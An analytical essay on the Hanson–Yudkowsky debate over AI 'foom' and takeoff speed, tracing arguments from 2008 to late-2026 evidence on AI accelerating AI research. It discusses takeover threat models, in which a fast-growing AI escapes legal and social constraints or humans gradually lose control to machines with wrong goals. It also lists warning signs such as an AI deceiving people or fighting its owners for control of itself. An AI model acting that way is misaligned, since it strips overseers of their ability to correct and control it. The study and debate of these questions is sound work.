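In 2008 Hanson thought the first machines with human-level ability would probably be emulations, or ems, which are working computer copies of particular human brains. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher and shared what he called the "old-timers" view of the field. In "A.I. Old-Timers", from May 2008, he explains that AI requires a great many small innovations, and that researchers who look for big ones mostly rediscover old ideas. The old-timers had a rough sense of how fast small innovations accumulate, so they expected AI to take a long time. Making an em requires good scanners, models of brain cells and cheap computers, but not an understanding of how the brain thinks. Hanson extended the trends in these technologies and expected ems in roughly two to six decades.

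"Emulations Go Foom" describes the race to build an em. The exclusive right to make an em that costs less than a human worker would be worth trillions of dollars. Hardly anyone could raise a trillion dollars for a project with a 1 percent chance of success, but once the price of such an attempt fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their mistakes. When one finally succeeded, the news would attract enormous investment to its rivals, and Hanson doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Ems would then become cheaper, multiply and do most of the world's work, and he thought the economy could begin to double in weeks as a result.

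A year is a long lead in an economy that doubles every few weeks, and Carl Shulman's guest post had built on this by describing a project that ran ems of its own engineers faster than people. In 2014 Hanson conceded part of the point, writing that he could at least see a plausible story of sudden gain for ems, because an em that almost works isn't very useful. A team whose copied brain doesn't yet speak coherently has nothing to sell and may go from failure to success in one step, whereas a team that sells slightly better software every year earns money and reveals its progress along the way.

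### The reply to Bostrom

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom thought a takeoff would likely last days, months or a few years rather than decades, and might leave a singleton, meaning one power with no effective rival. Hanson read the book and a few dozen reviews of it, and found that almost nobody mentioned what he saw as the main problem. He tried once more to explain it in "I Still Don't Get Foom".

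Hanson defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Brains and computers both do these tasks by combining modules, parts that each do a smaller job. Evolution gave people a large stock of good modules, and programmers have slowly built up libraries of them since the first computers. When a team improves a module, it usually sells access, which pays for its next project and lets others use the improvement. A system with broad abilities probably needs thousands of good modules, so a system that is far better at everything would need thousands of far better modules. Hanson thought this was much more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could produce.

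Hanson had already mocked the alternative in "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), in which someone discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become better at improving the theory, and soon rules the world. The story sounds silly because "better" covers many separate qualities, and Hanson thinks the same is true of "intelligent". In a 2010 post he imagined planners who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities and design one so good that the whole world moves there. He pointed out that the land around New York was worth trillions of dollars even though nobody deeply understood why the city worked, and that its value came from getting many details right. In his reply to Bostrom, he added a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures himself forging it alone and waving it about in the town square.

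Hanson accepts that better software may well help people write better software, but he says it will do so outside the project as well. So he asks what would let one small team innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, when everyone else is also trying as hard as they can.

A worked example shows how large that advantage must be. The numbers are an illustration, not Hanson's. Suppose a project has a share $s$ of the world's capacity, and its capacity doubles $r_p$ times a year while everyone else's doubles $r_w$ times. It draws level after

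$$T = \frac{\log_2(1/s)}{r_p - r_w}$$

years. With a millionth of the world's capacity, $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)$ is about 20, so the project needs 20 more doublings than everybody else. To manage that in four weeks, it has to double every 1.4 days while the world barely grows. Now suppose that both benefit from the same new tools, and the project doubles every 12 months while the world doubles every 15. The project has a real and lasting advantage, yet it needs about a hundred years to catch up.

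The result depends heavily on the starting share. A project that already has 1 percent of the world's capacity needs fewer than seven extra doublings. The formula also assumes that the project must match the whole world in everything, but Hanson later acknowledged that being vastly better at one key task, such as theft, might be enough.

Hanson's argument is strongest against the idea that intelligence is one thing that can be improved in a single place, but weaker against the possibility of a simple change that improves many modules at once. He said that in nine years of AI research he had never seen a choice of architecture (the overall plan of a system) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. But he had left the field some twenty years earlier, and his experience can't rule out a better architecture that nobody had tried.

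### Centuries to go

At the end of 2012 Hanson published an estimate of progress in AI. He had been asking experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. This calculation assumes that researchers can judge the distance to a goal nobody has reached and that the pace will stay the same, and both assumptions are uncertain.

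He still held roughly this view in September 2019, when he told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was at least a century away. He reasoned that if progress comes in small steps and nobody knows how many remain, there is no particular reason to think the end is five years off. Many AI researchers gave dates around fifty years ahead, but Hanson did not trust these. According to AI Impacts' summary, he thought that people give different dates if asked instead when most people will lose their jobs, and that they are overconfident about anything abstract and far away.

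Hanson also reaches a similar answer by extrapolating the trend in the share of the economy that machines have automated. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu agree that this gives "centuries or something", but reject the method. They would rather count the major abilities AI still needs to have a very large economic effect, and compare that with the number it gained in the past ten or fifteen years. If most jobs need several of the missing abilities together, automation could stay low for a long time while AI acquires them.

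### Why not wait?

If AI is centuries away and no single project will get far ahead of the others, most work on controlling it can wait. Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, starts from the observation that people usually learn to control things by dealing with actual examples. Nobody in the year 1000 could have worked out much about how to control cars or international courts.

In "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now" (2017), Hanson compares AIs to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals and in some ways smarter, yet none has destroyed the world. Outsiders rarely examine their motives or approve their actions in advance, relying instead on law, competition, social norms and politics. Hanson asks why these should not work on AIs too. He makes an exception for foom, in which a system quickly becomes stronger than everyone else combined. Such a system could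 ignore these constraints, and people's safety would then depend on its original design.

Critics responded that a slow transition could also go badly. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described one in which people hand over more and more decisions to machines that pursue slightly wrong goals, and gradually lose the ability to take them back. Hanson replied in "Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?" Economists have studied for decades what happens when people hire agents whose interests differ from their own, and Hanson said that these economic models do not show losses becoming enormous when the agent is much smarter. He challenged his critics to produce a model that did. The critics doubted that models of human employees, who live under human laws, apply to machines that could eventually change or escape those laws. Hanson's theory is better developed, but it covers the dangerous case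 only if the laws continue to hold.

In "How Lumpy AI Services?" (2019), Hanson discussed a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, such as translation or planning, often from different companies. Learning a new task would also be a separate service, so no system would need to improve itself. Hanson quoted three critics. Peter McCluskey worried that human checks on each step of a search for a cancer cure might delay it by months, tempting someone to use a single agent instead. Rohin Shah expected services to come first, but thought one large system trained on a whole task would eventually outperform a set of parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Richard Ngo noted that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that the only general intelligences we know, humans, are agents with open-ended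 goals.

Hanson compared them to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies. Economists have since found that a firm does best to make only what it must coordinate closely with its main business and buy the rest, so firms usually stop growing well before they become giant monopolies. He thought people who knew little about software made a similar mistake about large programs. Shah's point is harder to answer than the comparison suggests, because it concerns what had happened to AI systems, and firms are at best indirect evidence of that.

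### Chatbots and foom liability

Hanson (2023) restated his position in *AI risk, again* after ChatGPT's release, because so many people were saying that such systems might have killed everyone. He called the timing odd, since chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden plans that people feared. He argued that a transition of about a decade would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal bad behaviour. A rapidly growing AI would also have to manage enormous internal coordination problems, as large firms do.

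Critics answered that training can adjust every part of a neural network towards one objective, something no chief executive can do to a workforce. They also questioned how anyone could predict the length of the next transition from three earlier ones. Hanson separately argued that fear of nuclear power had led to rules that blocked most of its potential for seventy years, and he expected the same for AI if governments tried to slow it down.

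He did offer the worried something, which he called foom liability. Courts would make the owners of an AI pay for harm it caused whether or not they had been careless, and would add extra damages if the case resembled the start of a foom. He listed eight warning signs. The AI might be improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control of itself or stealing other people's property, and its owners might be failing to monitor it. The damages would be

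$$D = (M + H)\,F^{N},$$

where $H$ is the harm, $N$ is the number of these signs that contributed to it, and lawmakers choose the minimum $M$ and the multiplier $F$. As an invented example, take a harm of $10 million, with $M$ at zero and $F$ at 2. With none of the signs present the owners pay $10 million, and with five they pay $320 million. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to look for the signs beforehand.

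This suits Hanson's preference for law over advance control, and it would impose little burden if he is right that foom is unlikely. But it works only if dangerous systems cause smaller harms first, while courts can still hear the case, so it will not reassure someone who expects that the first serious failure cannot be recovered from.

### AIs as descendants

Hanson also came to think that fear of AI was partly prejudice. In August 2023 Tech News published an interview with him headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers", according to *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, his own list of coverage. He regards AIs as our descendants because people will make them, train them on human writing and fit them into human society. He expects their values to differ from ours, much as ours differ from our ancestors'. In the 2017 post he observed that every generation has lost control of the world to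 the next. Preventing this forever seemed to him "very hard, and not obviously worth solving". In a May 2023 post on an archived front page of Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to judge a future with AI by imagining one in which nobody ever builds an AI that could take control.

Hanson says the people who worry most about AI "other" the AIs, treating them as a hostile out-group because they are different. He also doubts that AIs would all take the same side. He compares them to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but don't unite because they have little in common besides being clever.

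The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024) replies at length to this charge and quotes Hanson as calling "hate" and "intolerance" fair words for the attitude. Carlsmith did not find all of the critique convincing, but thought it pointed to something real, since a wish to keep the future safe can become a wish to control everyone in it. Hanson's comparison is weakest where it treats a difference in values like a difference in origin, because an AI's goals may be a far better predictor of whether it will harm its makers than a child's birthplace is of whether the child will harm its parents. If ordinary training reliably gives AIs decent values, comparing them to children is reasonable, but the people Hanson criticises mostly worry that it won't.

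Hanson appears not to have changed his mind. On 25 September 2026 he published "Don't Other AIs", which begins with a chatbot's account of how humans usually treat out-groups.

### The blog since 2009

According to LessWrong, Overcoming Bias has been Hanson's personal blog since the split. He wrote it alone until co-bloggers joined in 2012, and from 2013 he was again its only regular author. In 2023 he moved it to Substack, a newsletter service.

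AI is now a minor subject on Overcoming Bias. Of the twelve posts published there between 18 September and 26 October 2026, only "Don't Other AIs" has AI in its title. Most of the others concern morality and cultural drift, Hanson's name for changes in a society's norms that happen without any test of whether they help it survive. In an interview for The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson* episode on humanity's successors, he warned that people are losing the adaptive abilities that once made civilisations robust, and argued that any worthy successor would need them. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find some way to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

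## The points in dispute and the evidence since 2008

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw the kind of AI that people use today. Hanson thought brain emulations would probably come first, and in 2014 he still expected ordinary software to rival people only "in centuries". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and software already does a good deal of skilled work.

Yudkowsky expected progress to come from people who understood how thinking works. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", one of his debate posts, he recalls a man who asked whether he was using neural networks, which solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky replied that he emphatically was not, and that not knowing how a system works cannot be what makes it work. The leading AI systems are now very large neural networks, and their makers still understand them poorly.

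### A few insights or a great deal of knowledge

Hanson doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better if Engelbart had seen modern software in advance. In his ebook with Yudkowsky, he writes that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

"I Heart Cyc" applies this to AI. After EURISKO, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that his staff had entered by hand since the 1980s. Lenat had concluded that researchers overrate architecture, and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He thought a system that knew enough could learn the rest by reading. Hanson found this plausible and expected any serious AI project to want Cyc's contents. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, and that a typed-in fact means almost nothing to a machine that could not have worked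 it out itself.

In October 2017 Google's DeepMind laboratory presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It used no human games or hand-designed features, and it passed human level after three days of playing against itself. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. The program had surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, without using any of it, and DeepMind had not needed parts from a market of specialised suppliers. Computers had gone from never beating a professional to being far stronger than all of them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against that speed, because reality was more extreme than his own position.

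Hanson answered that programmers have long had simple tools that beat people at many tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and he had never claimed that all such tools had been found. He still expected most work in the economy to need complicated combinations of tools, so he considered a program built mainly from one tool weak evidence about systems with broad abilities. A reader who leaned towards Hanson suggested that a better test would be whether AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex.

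Large language models have come fairly close to passing that test. Developers have used much the same basic design for conversation, programming and mathematics, and have made large gains by training bigger versions on more data. This counts against Hanson's picture of thousands of modules that firms improve separately and sell to each other. He could reply that the complexity has moved from the code to the billions of numbers that training adjusts. But one company can produce all those numbers in one training process, which is not how he expected broad ability to develop.

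The same models also support part of what Lenat and Hanson believed. AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge, but language models got most of their knowledge from an enormous stock of human writing. Lenat was right that a capable system needs a lot of knowledge, but wrong that people would have to type it in. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, improved with scale and spread to new tasks much earlier and faster than the view he had argued to Hanson implied. He treats this as an error on the side of caution. It also counts against him in one way, since he had said in 2008 that it would be some evidence against his view if programmers pushed an AI by hand to average human ability.

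### One project or many

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list of what lets one competitor get far ahead, and suggested more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. But only Hanson expected leaks and shared standards to keep rivals close together.

The leading companies' publicly released models are close in capability. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) put them level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and three points apart on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. A few weeks earlier Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. This fits Hanson's expectation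 well.

However, these comparisons leave out what the companies keep private. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use Carbon when the company announced it. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and the race to improve AI depends on those.

A study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic provides some evidence about secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic knows useful things its rivals don't, as a foom would require. But it also suggests that the rivals could use this knowledge if they obtained it, whereas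 in 2008 Yudkowsky expected improvements to be very hard to move from one AI to another. He was imagining projects with very different designs, while today's laboratories mostly build the same kind of network.

Theft could also close the gap. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Paul Christiano argues that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if their own models began to misbehave. Leaks make a single winner less likely, as Hanson said, but they do not make the transition safer if every competitor then has to hurry.

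Settling the question would require comparing the laboratories' best internal models on the same dates for a year or two. A small lead can grow quickly if only the leader benefits from feedback. If a laboratory that is three months ahead makes two years of ordinary progress in one year while the others make one, its lead grows to fifteen months. If all of them speed up equally, its lead stays at three months of ordinary progress. The close race so far is good evidence about what happens when people build AI with some help from AI, but much weaker evidence about what happens when AI does nearly all the work.

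### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

Progress can accelerate for reasons other than feedback, so evidence for recursive self-improvement has to show that AI itself is causing the speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of models that reason at length before answering, so a new method probably explains much of the acceleration.

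In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). "Leads" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share had been under 1 percent in February, and none of the work was fully autonomous in August (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would let the public follow how much AI research is done by AI.

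Anthropic got the figure by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated it. An obvious weakness is that the model was rating its own contribution. The figure also measures a share of the work, not of the progress. The remaining three quarters of the work could still limit how fast progress goes, which was Häggström's worry about bottlenecks.

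METR examined progress directly over eleven weeks, using Anthropic's test results, staffing data and surveys, and about fifteen interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

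Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated what a doubling would imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is

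$$R \propto \sqrt{L K}.$$

With $K$ unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at twelve.

Hanson and Yudkowsky could each cite this calculation in support of their position. Ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, so the need for experiments slows research considerably. But the additional labour comes from AI and could grow as AI improves, which is why Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The calculation depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see and on a formula that nobody has tested at this speed.

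Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, isolated one part of the process, the choice of which experiments to run. They gave each participant 40 hours on one advanced chip for each research problem. A model or a human expert described the experiments, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. There were eight problems and 24 experts, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. The main measure is

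$$m = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs}}{\text{computing time the model needs}}$$

to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores on this measure had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing time they took. They found no acceleration on this measure, and a doubling time of 14.6 months over the whole period. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 72 percent of those only combined known parts. This looks like the innovation Hanson described, where many modest improvements add up, although a few days on one chip leave little room for anything else.

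Further tests bear on how far the results apply to real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the two models they tried fell to 49 and 40 percent of their usual efficiency, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, to see whether thought could replace computing time. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent, but the interval around that estimate included no gain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

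The present disagreement is mostly about whether feedback can continue without more hardware. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, describes a "software-only singularity", in which AIs use a fixed stock of computing power more and more efficiently for research and perhaps achieve ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. Erdil is more sceptical, but his median date for full automation, 2040, is still far earlier than Hanson's forecast of a century or more.

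We could learn a good deal in the next year or two. If AI does more and more of the research but progress stays at double the old rate, ideas are getting harder to find almost as fast as the research labour grows. If progress keeps accelerating while computing power grows at its usual pace, the feedback is probably as strong as Yudkowsky thought. Neither result would show that a takeoff could happen in hours, because today's models need months of training in very large data centres.

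### Trends or mechanisms

Hanson denied that he was merely drawing analogies. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he argued that all reasoning ignores some details in order to use others. For example, to work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length and the weight of its head, but to see that you shouldn't hold it up in a thunderstorm, you need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. He wanted to apply abstractions that economists had already found useful in studying innovation and growth.

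Yudkowsky replied in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category largely determines the conclusion. He compared two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. You could note that other people have died from it, or you could know enough chemistry to see what it will do to his muscles. The second method can work even if nobody has drunk hemlock before. In an earlier post, "The Weak Inside View", he had given computer chips as an example of a trend that might not last. Chips improved at a steady rate while human engineers designed them, but that is a poor reason to expect the same rate when much faster minds design them.

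Hanson answered in "Test Near, Apply Far" that new theories are very easy to invent. He argued that people should test them on familiar cases with plenty of data before relying on them for the distant future, where mistakes are hard to notice.

Neither method has done well since 2008. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks badly wrong, and his forecast from growth modes is still untested because it concerns how fast the economy will grow after the transition. Yudkowsky reasoned from a mechanism and was right that AI would become important in building AI, but he was wrong about what kind of AI it would be and how people would develop it.

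Jaffe and Sherburn's results show why trends alone can't decide the matter. Over nine months, a doubling time of 14 months gives a 1.6-fold gain, while a doubling time of three months gives an eightfold gain. Someone extending past trends in late 2025 would have been about right on the quality of results but far off on efficiency. Yudkowsky's complaint about categories applies here, since the past data did not show which measure to trust. But his own theory would not have identified the date or the measure either. Only a long record of forecasts on many smaller questions could show which way of arguing works better, which is close to what Hanson proposed.

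### Why they did not converge

Under Aumann's agreement theorem, from 1976, two perfect reasoners with the same prior beliefs must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end, so knowing each other's estimates is not enough.

To prove this, call the two people Ann and Bob, let $A$ be the claim, and let $C$ be what is common knowledge between them. If it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is $q$, she would give $q$ in every situation that $C$ allows. Averaging over those situations gives $P(A \mid C) = q$. If Bob's estimate is $r$, the same reasoning gives $P(A \mid C) = r$. Both started from the same prior $P$, so $q = r$. They do not need to exchange their evidence, because each person's estimate is evidence of what that person has seen.

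Yudkowsky's "The Mechanics of Disagreement" explains how this fails between real people. You tell someone there is an 80 percent chance that a fair coin landed heads, which means your evidence favors heads by 4 to 1. They reply with 25 percent. If they trusted you fully, their own evidence must have favored tails by 12 to 1, and you should now say 25 percent too.

But suppose your evidence first seemed to favor heads by 40 to 1, and you had already reduced that to 4 to 1 to allow for your own errors. The other person thinks you are still overconfident and counts it as only 2 to 1. Their own evidence favors tails by 6 to 1. If you stand by your 4 to 1, you arrive at a 40 percent chance of heads while they stay at 25 percent, and further discussion of the coin will not help because you now disagree about your reliability.

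Knowing about bias doesn't necessarily resolve a disagreement, because it also gives people more reasons to discount each other. Hanson could suspect Yudkowsky of overconfidence in an untested theory, and Yudkowsky could suspect Hanson of applying economists' habits where they did not fit. In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky describes tiring himself out on a walk by asking why he believed a few large insights would solve most of AI. He found it hard to uncover his own reasons and did not see how Hanson could have uncovered them for him. He guessed that Hanson disagreed because economists treat minds as black boxes. In their models, he thought, AIs are like people but cheaper and more numerous, and nobody examines what would change if the minds themselves worked better.

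This account seems plausible, though it gives only one side. Hanson's belief in small innovations came from his own work in AI as well as from economics. Much of their disagreement came from different intuitions about how hard AI is, which each had built up over years and could not easily explain in a blog post.

### From foom to the speed of takeoff

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the dispute into something closer to a general framework. He wrote the speed of improvement as

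$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}},$$

where optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into the system and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Yudkowsky's case is that the system adds to the effort itself while the resistance stays low. The index of later material on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky includes a discussion of this chapter that Katja Grace hosted on LessWrong in 2014.

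Christiano became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff among people who worried about AI. In 2018 he defined it as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be enormously fast. He argued against foom on the grounds that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will build one that is slightly worse at it, which will already be changing the economy.

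In 2021 Yudkowsky discussed this at length with Christiano and with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo asked, much as Hanson had, what successful predictions Yudkowsky's deeper theories had made in advance. Yudkowsky told Christiano that the economy might change little until very late, because regulation and slow adoption would hold back earlier systems. He also complained that Christiano too rarely named specific events that his own view allowed or ruled out. The two argued over whether a program that learned video games from much less play than earlier programs was the kind of jump Christiano should find surprising.

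Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear test of their disagreement. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at under 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard. Given those estimates, the result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, at about two to one, though two companies getting there in the same month fits Hanson's view.

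Jane Street, which had hosted the 2011 debate, planned a new panel on the question for October 2026. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Kokotajlo, Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. In November Christiano told Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.
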